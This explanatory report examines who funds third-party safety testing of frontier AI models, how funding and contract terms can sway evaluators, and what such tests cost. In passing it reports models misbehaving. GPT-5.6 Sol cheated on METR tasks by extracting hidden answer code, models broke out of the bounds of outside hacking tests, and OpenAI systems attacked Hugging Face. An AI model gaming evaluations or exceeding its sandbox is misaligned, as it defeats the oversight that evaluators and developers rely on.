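# Who Pays for Frontier AI Model Testing, and the Incentives Each Funding Model Creates

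## Who tests frontier AI models and how money can sway them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train these models and test them before release. Some of these tests are dangerous-capability assessments, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm (for example, by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks) or could act beyond human control. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that run such tests or review the developer's safety evidence. They need funding to pay for staff and computing.

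Outside testing before release is mostly voluntary. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes a system that depends on developers choosing to give evaluators access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. An evaluator's need for fees from the company it tests can weaken that independence, and so can its need for free computing, access to an unreleased model, or an invitation to the next round of testing.

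### What a third-party evaluator does

Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, divides evaluators' work into two jobs, generating facts and analysing evidence. An evaluator that generates facts runs experiments on a model, for instance by setting it hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An evaluator that analyses evidence reads what the developer has already found and judges whether the developer's conclusion follows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes another role, in which outside specialists design tests for a developer's internal use because its own staff lack the expertise. These specialists are close to ordinary contractors, and the public may never see their findings.

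METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how a fact-generating job works. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies and studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers), a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire. Because details of unreleased models are sensitive, METR (2026) shares them only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model only by a codename.

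METR then ran Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved the text before METR published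 it on 26 June 2026.

So the company under test supplied the model, some of the evidence behind the conclusion, and the permission to publish. It paid no fee.

### The testers and their possible payers

METR is one of a small group of organisations that test frontier models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), citing quickly growing market demand for its research and evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According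 to NIST, the two bodies have run a joint pre-deployment test, and CAISI has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Commercial firms such as EquiStamp also build and run evaluations.

The developer is the most obvious payer. When a developer both chooses and pays its tester, the arrangement is called client-pays, as in most financial auditing. A philanthropist can also pay. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo Research's general support. A government can fund its own institute through an appropriation, which is money a legislature grants to a public body, usually for one year. The industry can pay collectively through a compulsory levy or a pooled fund that no single company controls. Insurers have a reason to pay if they would bear the cost of an accident, and so do customers who want to know what they are buying.

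In practice, these funding models are often mixed. Apollo Research has received grants and now also responds to market demand. Evaluators can also receive in-kind support, mostly free model use and computing, so one that refuses a developer's money may still run its experiments on the developer's machines. Writing a test and running it can also be separate jobs, paid for by different parties. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to get tests written: by governments themselves, by governments working with contractors, by third parties with government grants, or by AI companies.

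### Influence without a false result

A payer that wants a favourable result rarely has to ask for one, because it can choose the tester. This is the central complaint of LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay on schemes for licensing private safety certifiers. Connecticut enacted one such scheme in spring 2026, a pilot under which a state department may approve up to five certifiers, whose certification would help a company in court. LawAI points out that under this law and several similar proposals, developers would typically select and pay their certifier. A strict certifier then risks losing customers to a lenient one.

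A developer's choice of tester matters even when no fee is paid. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations going back to 2023 and marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. Only the developer can give a tester access to a closed model that is not yet on sale.

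Narrowing the scope is subtler, because the danger can lie outside the agreed question even if the tester answers it truthfully. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, using remote access and five tasks, to see whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its makers intend). METR stated these limits openly, and nothing suggests that Anthropic set them to hide something. But a reader who saw only that an independent body had tested the model could still conclude far more than the test showed.

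Time and access are part of scope too. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected some of the published windows: three weeks for METR's work on GPT-5 in August 2025, two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The testers and tests differ, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit what testers told Axios. Timing can matter more than length. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside tests until recently often took place on the final version shortly before public release, which is too late to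 prevent harm that arises while the developer is still using the model internally. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI began to pilot this arrangement with four assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the access well short of that standard.

Governments also set the scope of testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce. A legislature can set the scope badly even when no developer is involved. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment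 Right* cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Testers also depend on developers for future work. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, because developers give access voluntarily. Chan thought that short testing windows and limited access resulted from this dependence. Fees can also create pressure to please the client, as they have in accounting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They add that individual assessors may also depend on AI companies, because they hold shares from an earlier job at one or hope to work for one later.

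METR has described this pull in its own work, even though no fees were involved. In early 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the process. Any company could withdraw silently before approving its non-public information for publication. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but this is unusually direct evidence that the wish to keep a relationship can shape what an evaluator publishes.

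Developers can also control what is published after the tester has reached a view. The terms vary widely, even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

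When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Developers have real secrets, so some review is hard to avoid. But readers may then get a conclusion without the facts behind it, which Buck calls "evidence-laundering" (he doesn't mean it as an insult). They have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so it matters more who funds the evaluator.

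Finally, a payer may decide whether the organisation survives, because losing its only large funder can force it to close. Koivula and Tlaie describe many assessors as relatively small and therefore vulnerable to dependence on AI companies, and they call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. The risk depends largely on an organisation's other sources of income. Buck notes that Redwood Research would regret losing its official relationships with developers, but that the loss would not threaten its existence. A funder can have influence without making a threat, since a director who must raise next year's budget can guess what the main funder would dislike.

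### Six questions for comparing ways of paying

The same channels exist wherever one organisation checks another, so the same six questions apply to a pollution auditor, a bond-rating agency and an AI evaluator.

1. Who chooses the tester? It may be the firm under test, the payer, a regulator, or some body that stands between them.
2. Who sets the scope? This covers the questions asked, the version of the model, the time allowed and the depth of access.
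3. Does pay depend on the finding? Contingent payment can push either way. A reward for each flaw encourages a tester to look hard, while a fee that arrives only with a pass encourages it not to.
4. Can the payer stop the money? A contract that lapses next month leaves a tester more exposed than a grant already in the bank or a charge fixed in law.
5. Who controls publication? What counts is who may approve, redact or veto a text, and whether the tester may disclose that somebody did.
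6. Who benefits without paying? A published test is useful to rival developers, customers and the public, whether or not they contributed. If enough of them leave the bill to others (free riding), the test may never happen.

### Biased findings and missing tests

A funding model can fail by biasing the results of the tests it pays for or by leaving tests unfunded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no agreed way to measure whether a more powerful AI system would act against human control. Unsettled methods leave plenty of room for bias, because evaluators have to make judgement calls, and pressure can sway those calls without anyone lying. METR published all three estimates of Sol's time horizon from the same data: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. An evaluator anxious about its next contract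 could have justified publishing only the lowest, since METR's standard method produced it.

Lack of money can also leave a test unbuilt, without any bias of this kind. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Doing so from testing alone would have required more hard tasks, which somebody has to pay to have written. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his firm had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

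The two failures can look identical from outside, because neither produces an alarming result. Their remedies may conflict. A rule against taking developers' money removes one source of pressure on findings, but it also removes the richest funder, and some tests may go unwritten if no one else pays for them. Developer fees can pay for those tests, but the developer can then threaten to withhold payment.

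## What a dangerous-capability assessment costs

Published costs for testing AI models range from about $20, for running one model once through a short customer-service benchmark, to about $2 million, for an eight-week trial in a biology laboratory. Evaluators rarely publish the full cost of assessing one model for one danger, so an estimate has to start from the separate costs of model usage, task writing, human comparison runs, laboratory work, staff and security.

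### Running the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In an agent benchmark, the model works through many steps on each task, reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes. The developer charges for the text the model processes at every step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run.

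Single runs can cost far more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed later data from the same leaderboard. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). The median cost of running one agent through the whole suite was about $800, and the most expensive run of a single benchmark cost $2,829. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of a longer software benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

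These sums are modest because they buy a single pass at ordinary settings. A dangerous-capability assessment is meant to measure what a model could do for someone who tried hard, which takes more computing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%. Results were still improving at the largest budget, so even that test did not reach the model's limit. An evaluator who could afford only 10 million tokens would have understated the danger, even if it reported its results honestly.

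Evaluators can save money by running fewer benchmark tasks, but this suits other purposes better than dangerous-capability assessment. Ndzomga found that evaluators could drop 44–70% of a benchmark's tasks, keeping those of medium difficulty, and still rank agents in nearly the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. A ranking is enough for choosing between products, but an evaluator judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score itself and the hardest tasks, which this method discards.

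### Writing tasks and paying people to attempt them

The first cost of an assessment is writing the tasks. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the organisers of the laboratory trial puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark on new models, but the organiser notes that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so evaluators soon have to pay for new ones. Some tasks also require expensive materials, such as the unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp would have to buy.

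METR's time-horizon method adds the cost of human baselines, which are timed attempts at the same tasks by skilled professionals. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's original suite of 170 tasks used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work in another study. At that rate, the original baselines would have cost about $380,000.

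Longer tasks raise this cost. At $150 an hour, one attempt at an 8-hour task costs $1,200, and one at a three-week task costs $18,000. Evaluators need longer tasks because models keep becoming able to complete the short ones. Most of the tasks behind METR's first estimates took contractors 8 hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) noted that frontier models could already complete many of them. METR released an expanded suite in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described that suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too many of its tasks for it to measure them well.

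In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents rebuilding complex programs, a job that would take a person weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

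The cost of model usage also rises with task length, possibly more than proportionally. The philosopher Toby Ord used METR's cost data to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work they replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Newer models will have different prices and can presumably do two-hour tasks for less, but a model near the limit of its ability may still be expensive.

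An evaluator can save money by paying fewer people to attempt the tasks, but the results will be less precise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for tasks with few or no successful human attempts. The rate at which time horizons double barely changed, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. Baselines built on few human attempts may therefore be good enough to show a trend, but not to show whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold.

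More money may not fully solve the problem, because people increasingly dislike working without AI. In a METR follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up. Hiring people to work without AI on tasks that last weeks will probably be even harder.

### Trials in a biology laboratory

A model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either internet access alone or internet access plus frontier models. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to complete five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The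 three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus, and attended for more than 22,000 hours in total. The researchers also needed an equipped laboratory, ethics approval, safety training, an independent statistician and couriers to carry samples so that the assessors would not know which group had produced them. According to the organiser's essay, four people worked on the trial for over a year. The essay describes skilled staff, especially in operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies are hard to do well and can take months.

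The trial cost $1.9 million but did not give a firm answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success. A clearer result would need more participants or more time.

Computer-based trials avoid most of these costs, but they don't measure performance in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%. A policymaker who saw only that result would probably be more worried than one who saw only the laboratory trial. The tasks and participants differed, so neither result refutes the other, but the cheap test can't replace the expensive one here.

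Four newer frontier models were released while the laboratory trial was running. The organiser proposes a separate series of trials, about one every six months, instead of a trial for each release. It notes that most costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is straightforward. At the first trial's price, two a year would cost $3.8 million. No single developer has much reason to pay for evidence that also covers its rivals' models. This trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

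### Staff who could work for a developer instead

Labor remains a large expense even when the tests are automated. METR normally runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and several people must review suspicious results. That review can change the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's playbook, it also cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

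Few people can do this work, and developers want to hire them too. In March, METR (2026) advertised $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to run its cloud systems. In August, it offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. In 2024, it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The jobs differ, so these figures are only a rough sign of how pay has changed.

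METR's *Careers* advertises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs". METR has little choice, because checking a developer's safety argument requires knowledge of how frontier models are trained, and developers pay for the same knowledge. METR has told donors that it competes directly with developers for staff, and that fundraising limits its hiring as pay at AI companies rises. Developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot. So when developers raise pay, independent testing gets more expensive even if the tests stay the same.

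This helps explain the size of METR's budget request. In late 2025, METR told supporters that each of its three main workstreams (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Assuming one employee costs $500,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $5 million would pay for ten people and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

### Keeping secrets in, and now models too

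Developers will not give access to an unreleased model to an organisation that might leak it, so evaluators have to pay for security. METR restricts logins to approved devices, monitors activity logs for intruders, makes a separate secret copy of its code for each evaluation, and has its security tested and audited at least once a year. It also has SOC 2 Type I certification, a standard outside check on how a company's security controls are designed. Most of these costs stay the same however many models an evaluator tests, so they take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget.

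Testers now have to contain the models as well as keep intruders out, which was the main worry until recently. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests run by two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. Models from other developers had done the same. The institute's monitoring caught the activity three days after the evaluation began. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Irregular paused its evaluations, started an audit and added safeguards. OpenAI began reviewing its rules on isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting for outside tests.

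OpenAI gave no cost figures for any of this, but the work clearly takes paid staff time. Engineers have to build an isolated environment and check that it is isolated, someone has to watch the tests and be able to stop them, and salaries continue while evaluations are paused. Testers can't avoid these costs just by making the tests milder, because they often turn safeguards off to learn what the model can do without them.

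### A worked budget for one model and one danger

Not every assessment needs all of these parts. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed one risk area, AI research and development, under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on one long task, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The budget below is for a more ambitious assessment, which tests whether a model can complete long software projects on its own. The evaluator has to write new tasks because the old ones are now too easy for models.

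The hourly rate of $150 and the six model runs per task follow METR's practice. The other figures are assumptions. The evaluator writes 40 tasks, writing and checking each one takes twice as long as solving it, and three people attempt each task. Model usage costs $15 for every hour a person would need to do the task, which is close to Ord's figure for GPT-5 on short tasks. Three evaluators and one security engineer work for three months, each costing the $500,000 a year assumed above.

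| Item | Calculation for 16-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Writing tasks | 40 tasks × 32 hours × $150 | $192,000 | $384,000 |
| Human baselines | 120 attempts × 16 hours × $150 | $288,000 | $576,000 |
| Model usage | 240 runs × 16 hours × $15 | $57,600 | $115,200 |
| Evaluation staff | 3 people × 3 months | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Security and containment | 1 person × 3 months | $125,000 | $125,000 |
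| **Total** | | **$1,037,600** | **$1,575,200** |

Doubling the task length to 32 hours raises the total by only 52%, because the staff and security costs stay the same. Doubling it again, to 64 hours, would raise the total by a further 68%, to about $2.65 million, because the costs that grow with length would make up a larger share of it. These estimates are probably too low, since they hold staff costs flat even though longer tasks probably take longer to review.

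Model usage is the least certain item in the budget. At Ord's higher figure of $120 an hour, it would cost $460,800 for the 16-hour tasks and bring the total to about $1.44 million. In the study that The Decoder described, METR allowed each of six models up to $10,000 of computing on one open-ended problem. If each of the 240 runs here used that much, model usage would cost $2.4 million. Free access from the developer could therefore be worth very little or more than half the total cost, depending on how much computing the evaluator lets the model use.

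Testing a second model with the same tasks would cost about $560,000 if the tasks were still hard enough. But in the 16-hour case, the evaluator has to spend $480,000 on tasks and human baselines before it tests anything, and a testing window of a few days is too short for that work to start after a developer hands over a model. A grant or a standing budget can pay for this preparation in advance, while a fee for each assessment arrives too late unless the evaluator has savings or can borrow.

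These are small amounts for a developer. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would take in the $1.04 million for the 16-hour version in about 55 minutes, and the roughly $15 million for METR's three workstreams in about 13 hours. For an evaluator, the $1.04 million assessment would use up about a fifth of a $5 million workstream budget. Open Philanthropy's $2.2 million recommendation for Apollo Research would have covered two such assessments.

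## Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators they pay

In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it offered payment to every outside organisation that assessed its models. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to fund a much larger programme of outside evaluation. Both arrangements follow the client-pays model.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. From inside Anthropic, they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. They can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety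 commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR sought about $15 million for its three main workstreams in 2026. The $1 billion is expected investment, so we can't infer Accenture's fee from it. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly.

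Accenture will presumably want to earn back its own investment, and only a few companies train frontier models, so it has a reason to be an evaluator those companies like to hire. It also has a reason to protect its reputation, because a developer gains little from an evaluation that nobody believes.

Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, a consulting practice built around its Claude models, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc adds that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. So Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt the models it will now evaluate. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture could lose some of that consulting work even if Anthropic welcomed the finding. Arthur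 Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. It may well be one, since an evaluator who knows how customers use a model has a better idea of what to test. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one contract.

Anthropic pays its own evaluator and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc, it would prefer the money to come from pooled or government sources, but neither exists yet. A pooled fund would put some distance between Anthropic and its evaluators. It would also share the cost with rivals, which could otherwise benefit from staff and methods that Anthropic had paid to develop. For now, Anthropic chooses the evaluator and could presumably stop funding it. Outsiders also have no agreed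 standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that it had sometimes paid private consultants for evaluation work. Four months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out a general policy of offering compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it. Under the policy, compensation can be direct payment, subsidised model use (for example, through API credits) or both, and it never depends on the results.

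The ban on contingent payment covers only the current job. OpenAI could pay an assessor in full for a harsh report and hire someone else next time without breaking its promise.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with assessors, which give it a lot of control over publication. Assessors may use their work for research, academic publication or education if the use is non-commercial and they don't reveal confidential information without written permission. They must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds, so assessors have to trust it not to withhold approval for other reasons.

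The definition of confidential information is broad as well. It includes the Supplier's own work product, so an assessor's discoveries are confidential by default. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so an assessor might need permission to reveal its fee.

In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and non-commercial research on model versions that are generally available to the public is exempt. But assessors often test early versions, some of which are never released. If an assessor found dangerous behaviour in an early version, and OpenAI then trained and released a different one, the assessor could publish its tests of the released model under that exemption but would still need approval to describe what it had found in the earlier one. The excerpts are illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

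### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The promise came after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors, at least two of which take no fee.

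| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice | Probably a fee, since Apollo generally charges for its work |
| Goodfire | Researchers who analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff | Resembles contract work, according to Mowshowitz |
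| METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | None, since METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

Goodfire may have more at stake than a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable without a sale. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about more than money. But if a sale at a similar price were still possible, it would matter far more to Goodfire's owners than payment for an assessment.

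The unpaid assessors also work within limits that OpenAI controls. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of its pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

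These terms are still better than the 2025 excerpts in one respect, because they spell out the assessor's right to disclose the limits on its work. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

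Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's.

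OpenAI had already published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principles include giving a developer time to fix problems before they are published. This is reasonable when a published flaw could help an attacker, but it also means the public may first hear of a problem after the developer has a solution to announce.

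### Apollo's case for charging

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluation should be modeled on larger, well-established industries and that evaluators deserve fair compensation. Until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising", Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value.

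Testing is expensive, which makes this position easier to understand. If the developer doesn't pay, a donor or a government has to, even though the developer could easily afford it.

Apollo also published four rules from its internal policy on conflicts of interest:

1. It takes no work where compensation depends on the outcome.
2. It accepts no other grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
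3. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation sits out its evaluation.
4. It takes no work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The second rule explains why Apollo specifies a market price. A developer can give a general grant of any size for any reason, so the grant can easily become a reward for being agreeable. A market fee for defined work leaves less room for that, at least if outsiders can tell what the market rate is. They often can't, because there are so few buyers and sellers and contract terms may be confidential. The third rule addresses assessors who hold shares from an earlier job, a problem Koivula and Tlaie raised.

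None of the four rules limits how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer, or protects Apollo if a developer dislikes a report and doesn't hire Apollo again.

### What a harsh finding costs

Suppose that a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year and will soon decide whether to renew the contract for three more years. The evaluator thinks that renewal is 90% likely after a mild report and 60% likely after a harsh one. The expected cost of the harsh report is the fall in the chance of renewal, multiplied by the annual fee and the number of years at stake:

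(0.90 − 0.60) × $1 million × 3 = $900,000

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal. If it lowered the chance by only 5 percentage points, the cost would be $150,000. The evaluator's incentive depends on the drop it expects, even if the developer would have renewed anyway.

The annual fee should include all the income that the report puts at risk, which for Accenture could include consulting work on Claude as well as evaluation payments. But an evaluator that could quickly sell the same staff time to another client would lose much less than $900,000. One with specialised staff and no other buyer would lose nearly all of it.

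An evaluator that softens its report also risks getting caught. Suppose exposure would cost it $5 million in lost business. Softening would then save money on average only if the chance of exposure were below 18% ($900,000 divided by $5 million). Outsiders are less likely to notice a softened conclusion when the developer can keep the underlying evidence confidential. Broad confidentiality terms can therefore weaken an evaluator's incentive to be honest even if the developer never abuses them.

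The calculation leaves out the clients a tough evaluator might gain and any non-financial losses. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, but haven't finalised the details. Transluce has no fee to lose, but it could still lose its access.

### Proposals to protect paid evaluators

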